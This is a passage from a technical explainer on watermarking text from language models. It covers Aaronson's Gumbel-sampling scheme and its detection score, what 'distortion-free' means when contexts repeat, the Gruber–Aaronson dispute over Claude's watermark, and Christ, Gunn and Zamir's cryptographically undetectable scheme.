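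The average score follows from this. The terms $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ for $n$ uniform numbers behave like $n$ clocks that each ring after an average time of 1, and the largest term is the time at which the last clock rings. On average the first rings after $1/n$, the next $1/(n-1)$ later, and so on until the last clock takes another 1. The total is the harmonic number

$$H(n) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n.$$

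A marked token therefore scores 1 on average if its probability was 1, 1.5 if it was 1/2, and about 2.08 if it was 1/4. A token with probability 1 scores the same on average as unmarked text because it would have been chosen whatever its number was.

For probabilities whose inverse is not a whole number, the harmonic number has a continuous version:

$$H(1/p) = \int_0^1 \frac{1-u^{1/p}}{1-u}\,du = \psi\!\left(1+\frac1p\right) + \gamma.$$

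Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. For unlikely tokens, $H(1/p)$ is close to $\ln(1/p) + 0.577$, so the score grows as the token's probability $p$ falls.

Aaronson mentioned the function and the constant in his November 2022 lecture and said he was excited to share details soon. In August 2026 a reader of his blog, who had accepted that there would be no paper, asked where Euler's constant came from. Another reader posted ChatGPT's explanation that the expected score is a harmonic number.

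### The bound in terms of entropy

Before the draw, the expected score is the average of $H(1/p_i)$ over the tokens that might win, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-token example it is $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 2.08 = 1.79$. This average has a simple lower bound in terms of the entropy.

Plot $H(1/p)$ against $\ln(1/p)$. The curve starts at a height of 1 when $p = 1$, with a slope of $\pi^2/6 - 1 \approx 0.645$. As $p$ falls, the slope increases towards 1. The curve therefore never drops below the straight line with the initial slope:

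$$H(1/p) \ge 1 + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)\ln\frac1p.$$

Averaging both sides over the possible tokens turns $\ln(1/p)$ into the entropy, measured with natural logarithms:

$$\sum_i p_i H(1/p_i) \ge 1 + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

One bit equals 0.69 of these natural units, so each bit of entropy raises the expected score by at least 0.45. The table compares the bound with the exact average for several draws.

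| Draw | Entropy (natural units) | Average score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Obama" (0.99) or one other token | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| "grey" (0.73) or "overcast" (0.27) | 0.58 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Two equally good synonyms | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| "grey", "overcast" or "windy" | 1.04 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 6.91 | 7.49 | 5.46 |

A hundred independent draws between "grey" and "overcast" would score 143 on average, while chance gives 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A hundred draws like the one after "Barack" would average only 105, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

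The bound that Fernandez and colleagues prove for a text of $T$ tokens looks almost the same:

$$\mathbb{E}(S) \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\ln p_t\right).$$

But $p_t$ here is the probability of the token that the software chose at position $t$. They call the last factor the entropy of the completion, although entropy would also include the tokens that the software could have chosen but did not. Their bound is correct but much weaker when the model has many options. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the bound on the average score per draw is only 1.004, while the true average is 7.49. Sander and colleagues restated the bound in the same form in 2026.

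Fernandez and colleagues also show that the variance of the score is at most $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ per token for watermarked text, compared with 1 for unmarked text. The watermark therefore raises the average score without making it much noisier.

### Other scores for the same numbers

A detector that knew the model's probabilities could give more weight to the tokens that carry the most evidence. Fernandez and colleagues derive the best such score, the sum of $(1/p_t - 1)\ln r_t$. It gave extremely low p-values on unedited watermarked text. But any edit raised them to at least the p-values from Aaronson's score, because an edit also changes the probabilities the model computes for later tokens. Aaronson's detector avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probabilities.

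Lattimore's detector also does not use the probabilities, but it replaces $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ with $\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r}}$, up to a cap. A number of 0.99 then counts for 10 and a number of 0.5 for only 1.4, compared with 4.6 and 0.69 under Aaronson's score. This gives more weight to numbers very close to 1, which hold much of the evidence because unlikely tokens win only with such numbers. Lattimore proves that the new detector is close to the best possible for schemes that do not use the model for detection, under simplifying assumptions about how the model's probabilities vary. The proof does not show how much the detector gains on real text.

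*GumbelSoft* (2024) uses the Gumbel noise $-\ln(-\ln r)$ itself as the score. Its average is $\gamma$ for an unmarked token and $\gamma + \ln(1/p)$ for a marked one, so the expected gain from the watermark is exactly the entropy. The choice of score made almost no difference in a question-answering test with 100 tokens per text, where the probability that a watermarked text outscored an unmarked one was 90.8% with the Gumbel score and 90.5% with Aaronson's.

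### Strength and text quality

Gumbel sampling has no equivalent of the green-list scheme's bonus $\delta$, but a provider can strengthen the watermark by raising the temperature, which increases the entropy. Fernandez and colleagues tried this with Guanaco-7B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, using four tokens of context and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They detected the watermark in 43% of answers at temperature 0.8, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1, with about 150 scored tokens per answer. Raising the temperature also changes the text, because it makes unlikely words more common.

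At a fixed temperature, the proof implies that the watermark should not change a model's average accuracy on questions with short answers. Fernandez and colleagues tested LLaMA models on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.5% without a watermark, 20.4% with Gumbel sampling and 19.1% with a weak green-list watermark ($\delta = 1$). Both watermarks used four tokens of context.

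This evidence is weaker than it looks. On one coding benchmark, the model scored exactly 12.8% both without a watermark and with Gumbel sampling at all seven context lengths. Such identical scores suggest that the answers involved very little randomness, which would leave the watermark few choices to affect. The proof is a stronger argument that quality is unchanged, as long as contexts do not repeat.

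### The prototype at OpenAI

Aaronson worked out the scheme in the autumn of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told Filan that trolls who had impersonated people on his blog had partly inspired it, because he realised GPT would make such impersonation much easier.

In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson reported that Kirchner's prototype seemed to need only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal that a text came from GPT. He added that one could, in principle, work out which parts of a long text were probably GPT's. He gave no error rates and did not name the model or the kind of text Kirchner had used, but the figure is plausible. If the average score is 1.25 per token, 300 tokens score 375 on average, which is more than four standard deviations above chance.

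When Aaronson spoke to Filan in early 2023, OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons of deployment. His slides for a talk that May, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), described a "non-deployed prototype" with a "paper in preparation". OpenAI never deployed the scheme.

Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI's leadership had decided against watermarking mostly because they worried that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor that did not use it. He had given the same reason, "among other things", in his 2025 talk. For more on the decision, he referred readers to a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation.

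A law requiring all providers to watermark their text would remove the worry that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but the state's law covered only audiovisual content. After Anthropic announced its watermark for Claude in August 2026, he wrote that OpenAI was suggesting it would follow.

### What exists in writing

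In the AXRP interview, Aaronson gave the full rule and score and stated a theorem on how many tokens the detector needs, but he gave no proofs. His August 2023 blog post *Palate cleanser* links to the video and slides of a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to Fu, the slides in which Aaronson first outlined the method also contained no proofs. Readers have to get the proofs from others, such as Fernandez and colleagues or Goldwasser, who calls the scheme unpublished.

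*GumbelSoft* cites "Watermarking GPT outputs", by Aaronson and Kirchner, as a 2023 OpenAI technical report, but the entry probably refers to Aaronson's talks or slides.

The lack of a paper matters little for the mathematics, which anyone can check, but more for the prototype. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) mentions that OpenAI implemented the scheme internally, but Aaronson's brief remarks about Kirchner's tests are still the main public evidence of how well it worked there.

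## What "distortion-free" means when a context repeats

The proof that Gumbel sampling preserves each token's probability assumes fresh random numbers at every draw, but the watermark reuses its numbers when a context repeats.

Suppose a model writes ten weather reports in one answer, and each contains the same four tokens followed by an even choice between "grey" and "overcast". Ordinary sampling makes the same choice all ten times with probability $2 \times (1/2)^{10} = 1/512$. Gumbel sampling always makes the same choice, because it compares the same two numbers each time. Half of all keys give "grey" every time, and the rest give "overcast". Averaged over keys, each choice is still even, so the one-token proof holds. But the choices are not independent, because the first determines the other nine.

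A repeated context often produces the same token even when the model's probabilities have changed. They can change because the model reads the whole text, while the function reads only the last few tokens. For example, if the function assigns 0.60 to "grey" and 0.85 to "overcast", the scheme picks "overcast" whenever the model gives it a probability above 0.24. Once a repeated context has produced the same token as before, the next context is a repeat too, so the text can get stuck in a loop.

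A repeated context also produces the same green list, but the software still draws at random from the adjusted probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, "grey" and "overcast" have different colours under about half of all keys, in which case the ten choices agree with probability 0.28. Averaged over all keys, they agree about 14% of the time, which is far more often than 1 in 512 but far from always.

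### Three strengths of the claim

"Distortion-free" can mean at least three things. Let $p$ stand for the original model's probabilities and $q_K$ for those of the watermarked model with key $K$. A scheme is distortion-free for one token if, for every preceding text $x$ and every next token $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[q_K(y \mid x)\big] = p(y \mid x).$$

It is distortion-free for one text if the same holds for every complete answer $y_1 \dots y_T$:

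$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[q_K(y_1 \dots y_T)\big] = p(y_1 \dots y_T).$$

For many texts, a whole set of answers $x^1, \dots, x^n$ given under the same key must look like independent samples from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[q_K(x^1, \dots, x^n)\big] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x^i).$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, call this last property $n$-shot undetectability. Christ and colleagues use "undetectability" differently, requiring only that no efficient test can find a difference.

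In the weather example, the model gives ten "greys" a probability of 1/1,024, while the watermarked model gives them a probability of 1/2 when averaged over keys, so the second equation fails although the first holds.

Green lists distort the distribution of even a single token. At $\delta = 2$, they lower the probability of "grey" in the earlier example from 0.73 to 0.67, averaged over colourings. Gumbel sampling is distortion-free for one token. It is distortion-free for one text only if no context repeats within it, and for many texts only if no context repeats anywhere among them. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park et al., 2026) classifies the two schemes the same way for one token. It proves the one-token property for its own watermark and states that the proof does not cover a single fixed key or the distribution of whole texts. Many papers describe a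 watermark as "unbiased" or "distortion-free" without this qualification.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the one-text standard. By that standard Aaronson's scheme distorts the output, because the key makes certain short sequences of tokens more common than they would be without the watermark. They avoid this by using a long shared list of random numbers and never reusing a number within a text.

Aaronson makes a different claim, that a watermark need not lower the quality of the output because it only affects which of many about equally good answers the model gives. Both sides can be right, since a scheme can shift the distribution of texts without making them worse. Aaronson also credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with improving his scheme to reach true cryptographic indistinguishability, which implies that the original fell short of it. His claim about quality is weakest where contexts repeat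 so often that readers notice.

### Repetition in Alpaca's lists

Lists are such a case, and Kuditipudi and colleagues tested them on Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. They built EXP-hash, a version of Aaronson's scheme that seeds the random numbers with the previous $k$ tokens. They asked the model for 20 titles for a paper on watermarking language models, 20 names for startups and 20 films, using five different hash functions in place of five keys.

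With $k = 1$, the lists of titles often degenerated. With one hash function, Alpaca generated "Making Watermarks: Creative Approaches to Watermarking Language Models" twenty times. With another, 17 of the 20 titles were the same. With a third, no title was repeated, but every one began with "Watermarking Language Models". Kuditipudi and colleagues explain that Alpaca tends to put the same token, such as a comma or a line break, between the items of a list. When that token is the hash function's only input, every item starts from the same random numbers.

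With $k = 4$, most lists looked normal, but some were still noticeably repetitive. In one, title after title ended in "with Emerging Technologies". This result matters more for Aaronson's scheme, since his function also used the four preceding tokens.

The green-list scheme repeated itself much less than EXP-hash, even though it hashed only one token. Kuditipudi and colleagues suspect this is because the green-list scheme still draws at random from the adjusted probabilities. The 14% in the weather example is consistent with that explanation.

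The experiment shows that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because Kuditipudi and colleagues printed sample lists without measuring a rate of repetition and chose prompts likely to cause it. Their hash function added up the numbers of the previous tokens, so the same four tokens in a different order gave the same seed. A proper pseudorandom function would avoid this. But they point out that no hash function can solve the problem completely, because a context that repeats exactly must give the same pseudorandom numbers or the detector could not recompute them.

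A longer context repeats less often but makes the watermark easier to remove, as with green lists. With a context of $k = 4$ tokens, replacing every fifth token is enough to evade detection.

### Sampling normally when a context repeats

Repeated-context masking is a simpler remedy. The software records each context that occurs in the text, and when one repeats, it draws the token with ordinary randomness instead of the keyed numbers. Xie and colleagues credit the idea to Hu and colleagues and to the Google DeepMind team behind SynthID-Text, the watermark used in Gemini.

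Masking makes Gumbel sampling distortion-free for one text. The numbers for a new context are independent of all the numbers used before, so the next token has exactly the model's probabilities given the text so far. The same is true when a context repeats, because the token is then an ordinary draw from the model. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the model's probability for the whole text. In the weather example, the key determines the first choice and the other nine are ordinary draws, so all ten agree with probability 1/512 again.

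Masking leaves nine of the ten choices without a watermark. The detector has to skip those nine too, as Park and colleagues' detector does, because scoring unmarked tokens would only add noise. This loses less evidence than it seems to, because without masking all ten choices would have had the same keyed number, and a detector designed to avoid false positives would have counted it only once.

Masking loses more signal when the context is short. If the scheme hashes one token and "the" appears 50 times in a 1,000-token essay, 49 of the 50 tokens that follow "the" are unmarked. Sequences of four tokens repeat far less often in prose, but they do repeat in lists, tables and code. Cropping adds a small further loss. If someone publishes only the second half of an essay, the detector can treat the second occurrence of a context as the first and score a token that has no watermark.

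Xie and colleagues report that Gumbel sampling with masking still produced more repetitive and lower-quality text than other watermarks. This is surprising, because masking should, on average over keys, remove all the extra repetition within a text. The difference may come from the particular keys they used, or from similarities between different texts, which masking within each text does not prevent.

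### Many answers under one key

Masking starts afresh with every text, but a provider normally keeps one key for a long time. Suppose a thousand users send the same prompt. If the first context consists of the last tokens of the prompt, Gumbel sampling picks the same first token for all of them, so the second context is also the same. As long as no context repeats within the answer, all thousand users receive the same text, even at a temperature where ordinary sampling would have given them a thousand different ones. With another key, they would all have received a different text. Each user's answer therefore has exactly the right distribution only when averaged over keys.

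GumbelSoft, the variant whose score appeared in the previous section, restores some variety by adding a second, unkeyed random draw, but it loses the exact one-token guarantee, as Park and colleagues note.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, criticise the term "distortion-free" because it is based on the distance between the original model and the watermarked model averaged over keys. One could instead measure the distance from the original under each key, then average those distances. The two measures can rank schemes in opposite orders. The table applies both to the choice between "grey" (0.73) and "overcast" (0.27), taking the change in the probability of "grey" as the distance. The green lists have $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$.

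| Scheme | Distance of the average model | Average distance under one key |
|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Gumbel sampling | 0 | 0.39 |

With the key and the context fixed, Gumbel sampling turns a probability of 0.73 into either 1 or 0. On average, this is a larger change than green lists make with these settings. Some distance from the original model under each key is unavoidable, since Cai and colleagues prove that a watermark is hard to detect if the watermarked model stays close to the original.

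Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly under a fixed key. If the watermark is detectable, the distribution of answers must differ from the model's for some keys, and any such difference grows with the number of answers. They measure the overlap between two distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 only if the distributions are identical. For $m$ independent answers, the overlap is the coefficient for one answer raised to the power $m$, so it shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. A coefficient of 0.99, for example, falls below 0.01 after about 460 answers.

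The theorem does not contradict Christ and colleagues, because it allows tests that would need an impractical amount of time or an astronomical number of answers. It also assumes that the provider produces each answer independently. A provider could instead record every context it has ever marked, for all users, and never mark one twice. According to *BiMark* (2025), this is how Hu and colleagues achieve their many-text property. At a large service, however, the contexts in common phrases would be used up almost immediately, the thousandth answer to a popular question might contain hardly any watermark, and a detector that saw only one text could not determine which of its tokens to skip.

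Wu and colleagues also measured the effect on machine translation in two ways. In one test, they translated 1,000 different passages once each and compared the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations. In the other, they translated ten passages 1,000 times each under a fixed key. For each passage, they took the absolute difference between its average score and the original model's, then averaged these differences.

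| Watermark | Average BLEU, 1,000 passages | Average shift per passage, fixed key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| Green lists, $\delta = 2$ | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| Gumbel sampling with a long key | 20.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.4 | 2.5 |

The shift of 0.1 without a watermark is sampling noise. Green lists lowered the average score by more than two points. Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text left the average about the same, but for any one passage the fixed key moved the score by at least as much as green lists did. The key probably locks in a better translation than usual for some passages and a worse one for others, and these effects cancel out over many passages. The test covered only ten passages and did not include Aaronson's original scheme with hashed contexts.

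A user should therefore see no loss of quality on average across many different questions, but repeating a question in the hope of a better answer may keep producing nearly the same one.

### The dispute between Gruber and Aaronson

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic explained how its watermark for Claude would work. The next day the technology writer John Gruber attacked it on his blog, Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should always choose the best word it can. He described the watermark as a green-list scheme, which must sometimes promote a worse word over a better one, and concluded that "by definition it must make text worse". He dismissed Google's finding that users rated watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers about equally, arguing that nobody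 gives an answer a thumbs-down for naming bananas where pineapple would have been better.

Aaronson replied on his blog that Gruber did not understand how language models sample. Without the key, a user cannot distinguish pseudorandom choices from random ones. There was also no original document for the watermark to spoil, since the software had to pick one text from a probability distribution. Daniel Jalkut similarly argued in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that a watermark could compromise a piece of writing only if someone applied it after the writing was finished.

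In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber wrote that he already knew models choose words partly at random. He accepted that a watermark might be harmless if it changed only the source of the randomness, but he thought this highly unlikely and asked for examples to prove it. He argued that ordinary randomness is there to improve the prose, while the watermark's randomness serves another purpose. He also cited Anthropic's statement that code carries less of the watermark than prose, and argued that good prose needs the same exactness as code. He objected to any watermark that only the provider can check, regardless of its effect on quality.

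The purpose of a random number does not affect the text. If a scheme is distortion-free for one text, the average quality over keys is the same with the watermark as without it, by any measure, including Gruber's taste. Some keys promote a worse word in a given context, but other keys balance them by promoting the better one. The argument would fail if the rule for choosing words were connected to quality. Alex Meiburg, a reader of Aaronson's blog, gave the example of a rule that prefers sentences with an even number of words, which might be slightly worse. A pseudorandom function avoids this problem because its numbers have no relation to the meaning of the words.

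Code carries less of the watermark simply because it has less entropy, and in Aaronson's scheme nobody has to switch the watermark off to protect the code. Anthropic wrote that the watermark's "nudge" "wouldn't be applied" where only one answer is right, which may have misled readers on this point.

Gruber's objection does apply to green lists, where averaging over keys does not remove the harm, as the drop from 0.73 to 0.67 shows. Another of Aaronson's readers suggested that Gruber had learned about watermarks from an interactive essay that demonstrates a green-list scheme, and that his concern would be partly justified if Claude used such a scheme. Anthropic writes that Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness.

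A weaker form of the objection applies to Gumbel sampling without masking. Gruber could have cited Alpaca's lists, in which a detectable signal visibly harmed the prose. Aaronson replied that pseudorandom choices look just like random ones, but this assumes that the pseudorandom function never receives the same input twice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, to whom Aaronson referred readers for the full argument, called Anthropic's watermark a good thing with "zero downsides or costs". With masking, that is nearly true of the quality of a single answer, but answers lose variety when many people send the same prompt under one key.

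## Christ, Gunn and Zamir: watermarks that cannot be detected without the key

Masking repeated contexts preserves the distribution of a single text, but people who send the same prompt under one key may still receive the same answer. In May 2023, Christ and colleagues proposed a scheme that avoids this. It generates the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness, then feeds that opening and the key into the pseudorandom function that chooses the rest. Two answers to the same prompt almost always open differently, so the pseudorandom numbers that choose the rest are unrelated.

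### The three requirements

Christ and colleagues regard their definitions as the paper's main contribution. A watermarking scheme has three algorithms. Setup draws a secret key $sk$, Wat uses the key to answer prompts, and Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false. The security parameter $\lambda$ is roughly the length of the key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $\lambda$. A probability is negligible, written $\text{negl}(\lambda)$, if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in $\lambda$.

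Undetectability concerns a distinguisher $D$, an efficient algorithm that tries to tell the watermarked model from the original. $D$ can send any prompts, and can choose each one in light of the earlier answers. It has access to the original model and to a second model, which is either the original again or the watermarked version. At the end it outputs 0 or 1. The scheme is undetectable if, for every such $D$,

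$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}} = 1\big] - \Pr_{sk}\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Wat}_{sk}} = 1\big]\Big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

$D$'s output then reveals almost nothing about which model it was querying. Undetectability also protects quality, by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently, because if watermarked answers scored noticeably worse, the measure would be a distinguisher. A provider who publishes the key gives up undetectability, because anyone can then run the detector, but the text remains just as good if the measure of quality does not depend on the key.

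Soundness limits false positives. For every fixed text $x$,

$$\Pr_{sk}\big[\text{Detect}_{sk}(x) = \text{true}\big] \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

The guarantee does not cover someone who copies from watermarked output, since that text depends on the key.

A scheme that never marks anything and never flags anything is both undetectable and sound, so a third requirement is needed. A scheme is $b(L)$-complete if, for every prompt,

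$$\Pr_{sk,\;x \leftarrow \text{Wat}_{sk}}\big[\text{Detect}_{sk}(x) = \text{false and } H_e(x) \ge b(|x|)\big] \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $H_e(x)$ is the empirical entropy of the answer and $|x|$ is its length. The detector may miss an answer with little empirical entropy, but it must detect nearly every answer whose empirical entropy reaches the threshold $b$.

### Why predictable answers must stay unmarked

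The empirical entropy of an answer is $-\log_2$ of its probability under the original model. It equals the sum of $-\log_2 p_i(x_i)$ over all positions, where $p_i(x_i)$ is the probability of the bit or token that appeared at position $i$. In their slides, Christ and colleagues give an example of 13 bits. The first six were certain, and the others had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The empirical entropy is 10.0 bits, so the model would produce this exact string about once in a thousand tries.

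Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each half the time. By soundness, almost no key flags either answer. Under a typical key, the watermarked model could therefore produce a flagged answer only by saying something else, which users would notice.

The same argument applies to longer answers. An answer with $t$ bits of empirical entropy appears about once in $2^t$ responses, so anyone who repeats the prompt somewhat more often than that can measure its frequency and notice a change. Christ and colleagues prove that if a sound scheme marks a non-negligible share of answers with at most $t$ bits, a distinguisher can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in $t$. This could take thousands of queries at 10 bits, which is easy, but is infeasible at 128 bits.

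The average entropy of the model's answers would not work as a condition. A model that gives an empty answer 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits has more than 100 bits of entropy per answer on average, but no undetectable and sound scheme can mark more than about 1% of its answers.

Another theorem in the paper shows that undetectability has to assume limits on computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power could collect a moderate number of answers, try every possible key, and look for one that flags many of them. With a 128-bit key, this means trying about $3 \times 10^{38}$ keys.

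### From a secret list to a seed

The scheme works on bits. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so each token can have its own 17-bit code. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the software adds up the model's probabilities for all tokens whose codes start with the bits so far followed by a 1, then divides by the total probability of all tokens whose codes start with the bits so far. For example, suppose "grey" has probability 0.5 and code 00, while "overcast" and "windy" have probability 0.25 each and codes 10 and 11. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, the second bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if it is 0, the second bit must be 0.

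To choose each bit, the software takes a uniform number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if $u$ is at most the model's probability of a 1, as in Wang's example of the biased coin.

If the provider and detector shared a secret list of such numbers, they could watermark one answer without changing its distribution, but a second answer from the same list would be correlated with the first. To avoid this, the provider could give each answer a unique label $r$ and compute the number for bit $j$ as $F_{sk}(r, j)$, where $F$ is a pseudorandom function. But the detector would need to know the label. If it were a counter, the provider would have to keep a global count and the detector would have to try every value. If it were random, the software would have to put it in the text, which Christ and colleagues say is no better than appending "WATERMARK!".

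Their solution is to use the opening of the answer as the label. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the model's probability that the next bit is 1.
2. As long as the answer so far has less than $\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy, it draws the bit with ordinary randomness and adds the bit's empirical entropy to the total.
3. Once the total reaches $\lambda$, it stores all the bits so far as the seed $r$.
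4. For each later position $i$, it writes 1 if $F_{sk}(r, i)$ is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

An answer that ends before the total reaches $\lambda$ has no watermark, as the previous argument requires. The software can compute this total because it has access to the probability of every bit. Older methods of steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text, could only draw samples from a source, so they could not determine when they had collected enough entropy.

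The table shows seven bits of an answer with $\lambda = 3$, which is far too small for real use.

| Bit | Probability of a 1 | Pseudorandom number | Bit written | Empirical entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.15 | |
| 3 | 0.25 | none | 1 | 2.00 | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.90 |
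| 7 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The first three bits have 3.15 bits of empirical entropy, so the seed is 101. The key and the seed then determine the numbers for the other four bits. Bit 7 would have been 1 whatever its number was.

### How the detector finds the seed

For a number $u$ and a bit $x$, the score is

$$s(x,u) = \ln\frac1u \ \text{ if } x = 1, \qquad s(x,u) = \ln\frac{1}{1-u} \ \text{ if } x = 0.$$

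A 1 scores highly if its number was low, and a 0 scores highly if its number was high. In text unrelated to the key, each score is an exponential variable with mean 1, as in Aaronson's scheme. In watermarked text, the average is 1 plus the entropy of the bit in natural units, because

$$\int_0^{p}\ln\frac1u\,du + \int_{p}^{1}\ln\frac1{1-u}\,du = 1 - p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The detector cannot tell where the seed ends, since it would need the prompt to compute the empirical entropy. It therefore tries every possibility. For each $i$ from 1 to the length $L$ of the text in bits, it treats the first $i$ bits as the seed, recomputes the pseudorandom numbers for the rest and adds up the scores. It flags the text if, for any $i$,

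$$\sum_{j=i+1}^{L} s(x_j, u_j) > (L-i) + \lambda\sqrt{L-i}.$$

This threshold is $\lambda$ standard deviations above the chance average. In the example, the detector tries 1, 10, 101, 1011 and so on as seeds. Only 101 gives the numbers that the software used. With that seed, the four remaining bits score 5.73 in total, which is above the chance average of 4 but below the threshold of 10, so the detector does not flag such a short text.

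To prove soundness, Christ and colleagues show that a wrong seed passes the threshold with probability at most $(4/5)^\lambda$. Because the detector tries $L$ seeds, the chance of a false positive is at most $L(4/5)^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 128$ and a text of 500 tokens (8,500 bits), this bound is about 3 in a billion. The true rate is far lower, because the threshold is 128 standard deviations above the mean.

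### Why seeds almost never repeat

If two watermarked answers had the same seed, they would use the same pseudorandom numbers, which could make the watermark detectable without the key. But a seed has at least $\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy, so the model produces any particular seed with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. The chance that the seed of the $t$-th answer matches any of the $t-1$ earlier ones is therefore at most $(t-1)2^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 128$, the chance of any match among a trillion answers is below 2 in $10^{15}$.

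An adversary cannot force a match by choosing the prompts. If a prompt makes the model open every answer with the same sentence, that sentence adds almost nothing to the total, so the seed extends until the output contains enough randomness. Aaronson's function, by contrast, always takes the same number of tokens, however predictable they are.

A shorter seed makes a match more likely. The slides include a passage about music and mathematics that was generated with a 40-bit seed. At that length, the bound on the chance of a match reaches 45% after a million answers.

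As long as the seeds differ, the pseudorandom function never receives the same input twice. If the function were truly random, each answer would have exactly the original model's distribution. The software and the detector only query the function, so anyone who could efficiently distinguish the watermarked model from the original could also distinguish the function from a random one, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

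Undetectability therefore requires only that pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers have proved that one can build them from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) infers from the definition of undetectability that the schemes of Kirchenbauer et al., Aaronson and Kuditipudi et al. are all detectable. It also says that undetectable watermarks leave the output distribution unchanged, but the definition allows changes that no efficient test can detect without the key.

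### The entropy threshold and its cost

Theorem 5 in the preprint states that the scheme is complete with

$$b(L) = \frac{4}{\ln 2}\,\lambda\sqrt{L} \approx 5.77\,\lambda\sqrt{L}.$$

The proof holds the answer fixed. If the software wrote a 1 where its probability was $p$, the number $u$ is uniform between 0 and $p$, so the score is $\ln(1/p)$ plus an exponential variable with mean 1. For a 0, the score has the same form with $1-p$ in place of $p$. The total score is the empirical entropy after the seed, in natural units, plus the score that chance would give.

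The seed uses at most $2\lambda$ bits, which leaves at least $(2/\ln 2)\lambda\sqrt{L}$ bits, or $2\lambda\sqrt{L}$ nats. Half of this is enough to reach the threshold, and the other half allows for chance variation. The detector misses the text only if the chance part falls $\lambda$ standard deviations below its mean, which has probability at most $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. The proof omits the rare case in which a single bit has more than $\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy.

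Christ and colleagues suggest reading "enough empirical entropy" as "long enough", because natural language has a roughly constant amount of entropy per word. But with realistic numbers, such as $\lambda = 128$ and tokens with 2 bits of entropy and a 17-bit code, the guarantee starts only at about 2.3 million tokens. Even the average score doesn't reach the threshold until about 145,000 tokens. The theorem shows how the scheme behaves as texts grow, and a provider should not use its constants as settings. In practice, the provider would keep a long seed but lower the threshold from 128 standard deviations to several.

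The paper also describes a simpler scheme whose threshold is $6\lambda$ for a text of any length. If an answer has more than $6\lambda$ bits of empirical entropy, the software keeps generating new answers until it finds one that also exceeds this threshold and that the pseudorandom function maps to $b$ zeros. The detector checks for the zeros. But the false positive rate is $2^{-b}$ and the software needs $1 + 2^b$ attempts on average, so a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 requires about 1,000 generations per answer. Christ and colleagues leave open whether a scheme can be sound and efficient without needing more entropy for longer texts.

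### Detecting an excerpt

Deleting the opening of an answer removes the seed, so the detector finds no watermark. Changing a single word in the seed has the same effect, because the function then returns unrelated numbers. Inserting or deleting a word after the seed shifts the position of every later bit, so the rest of the text no longer matches its numbers.

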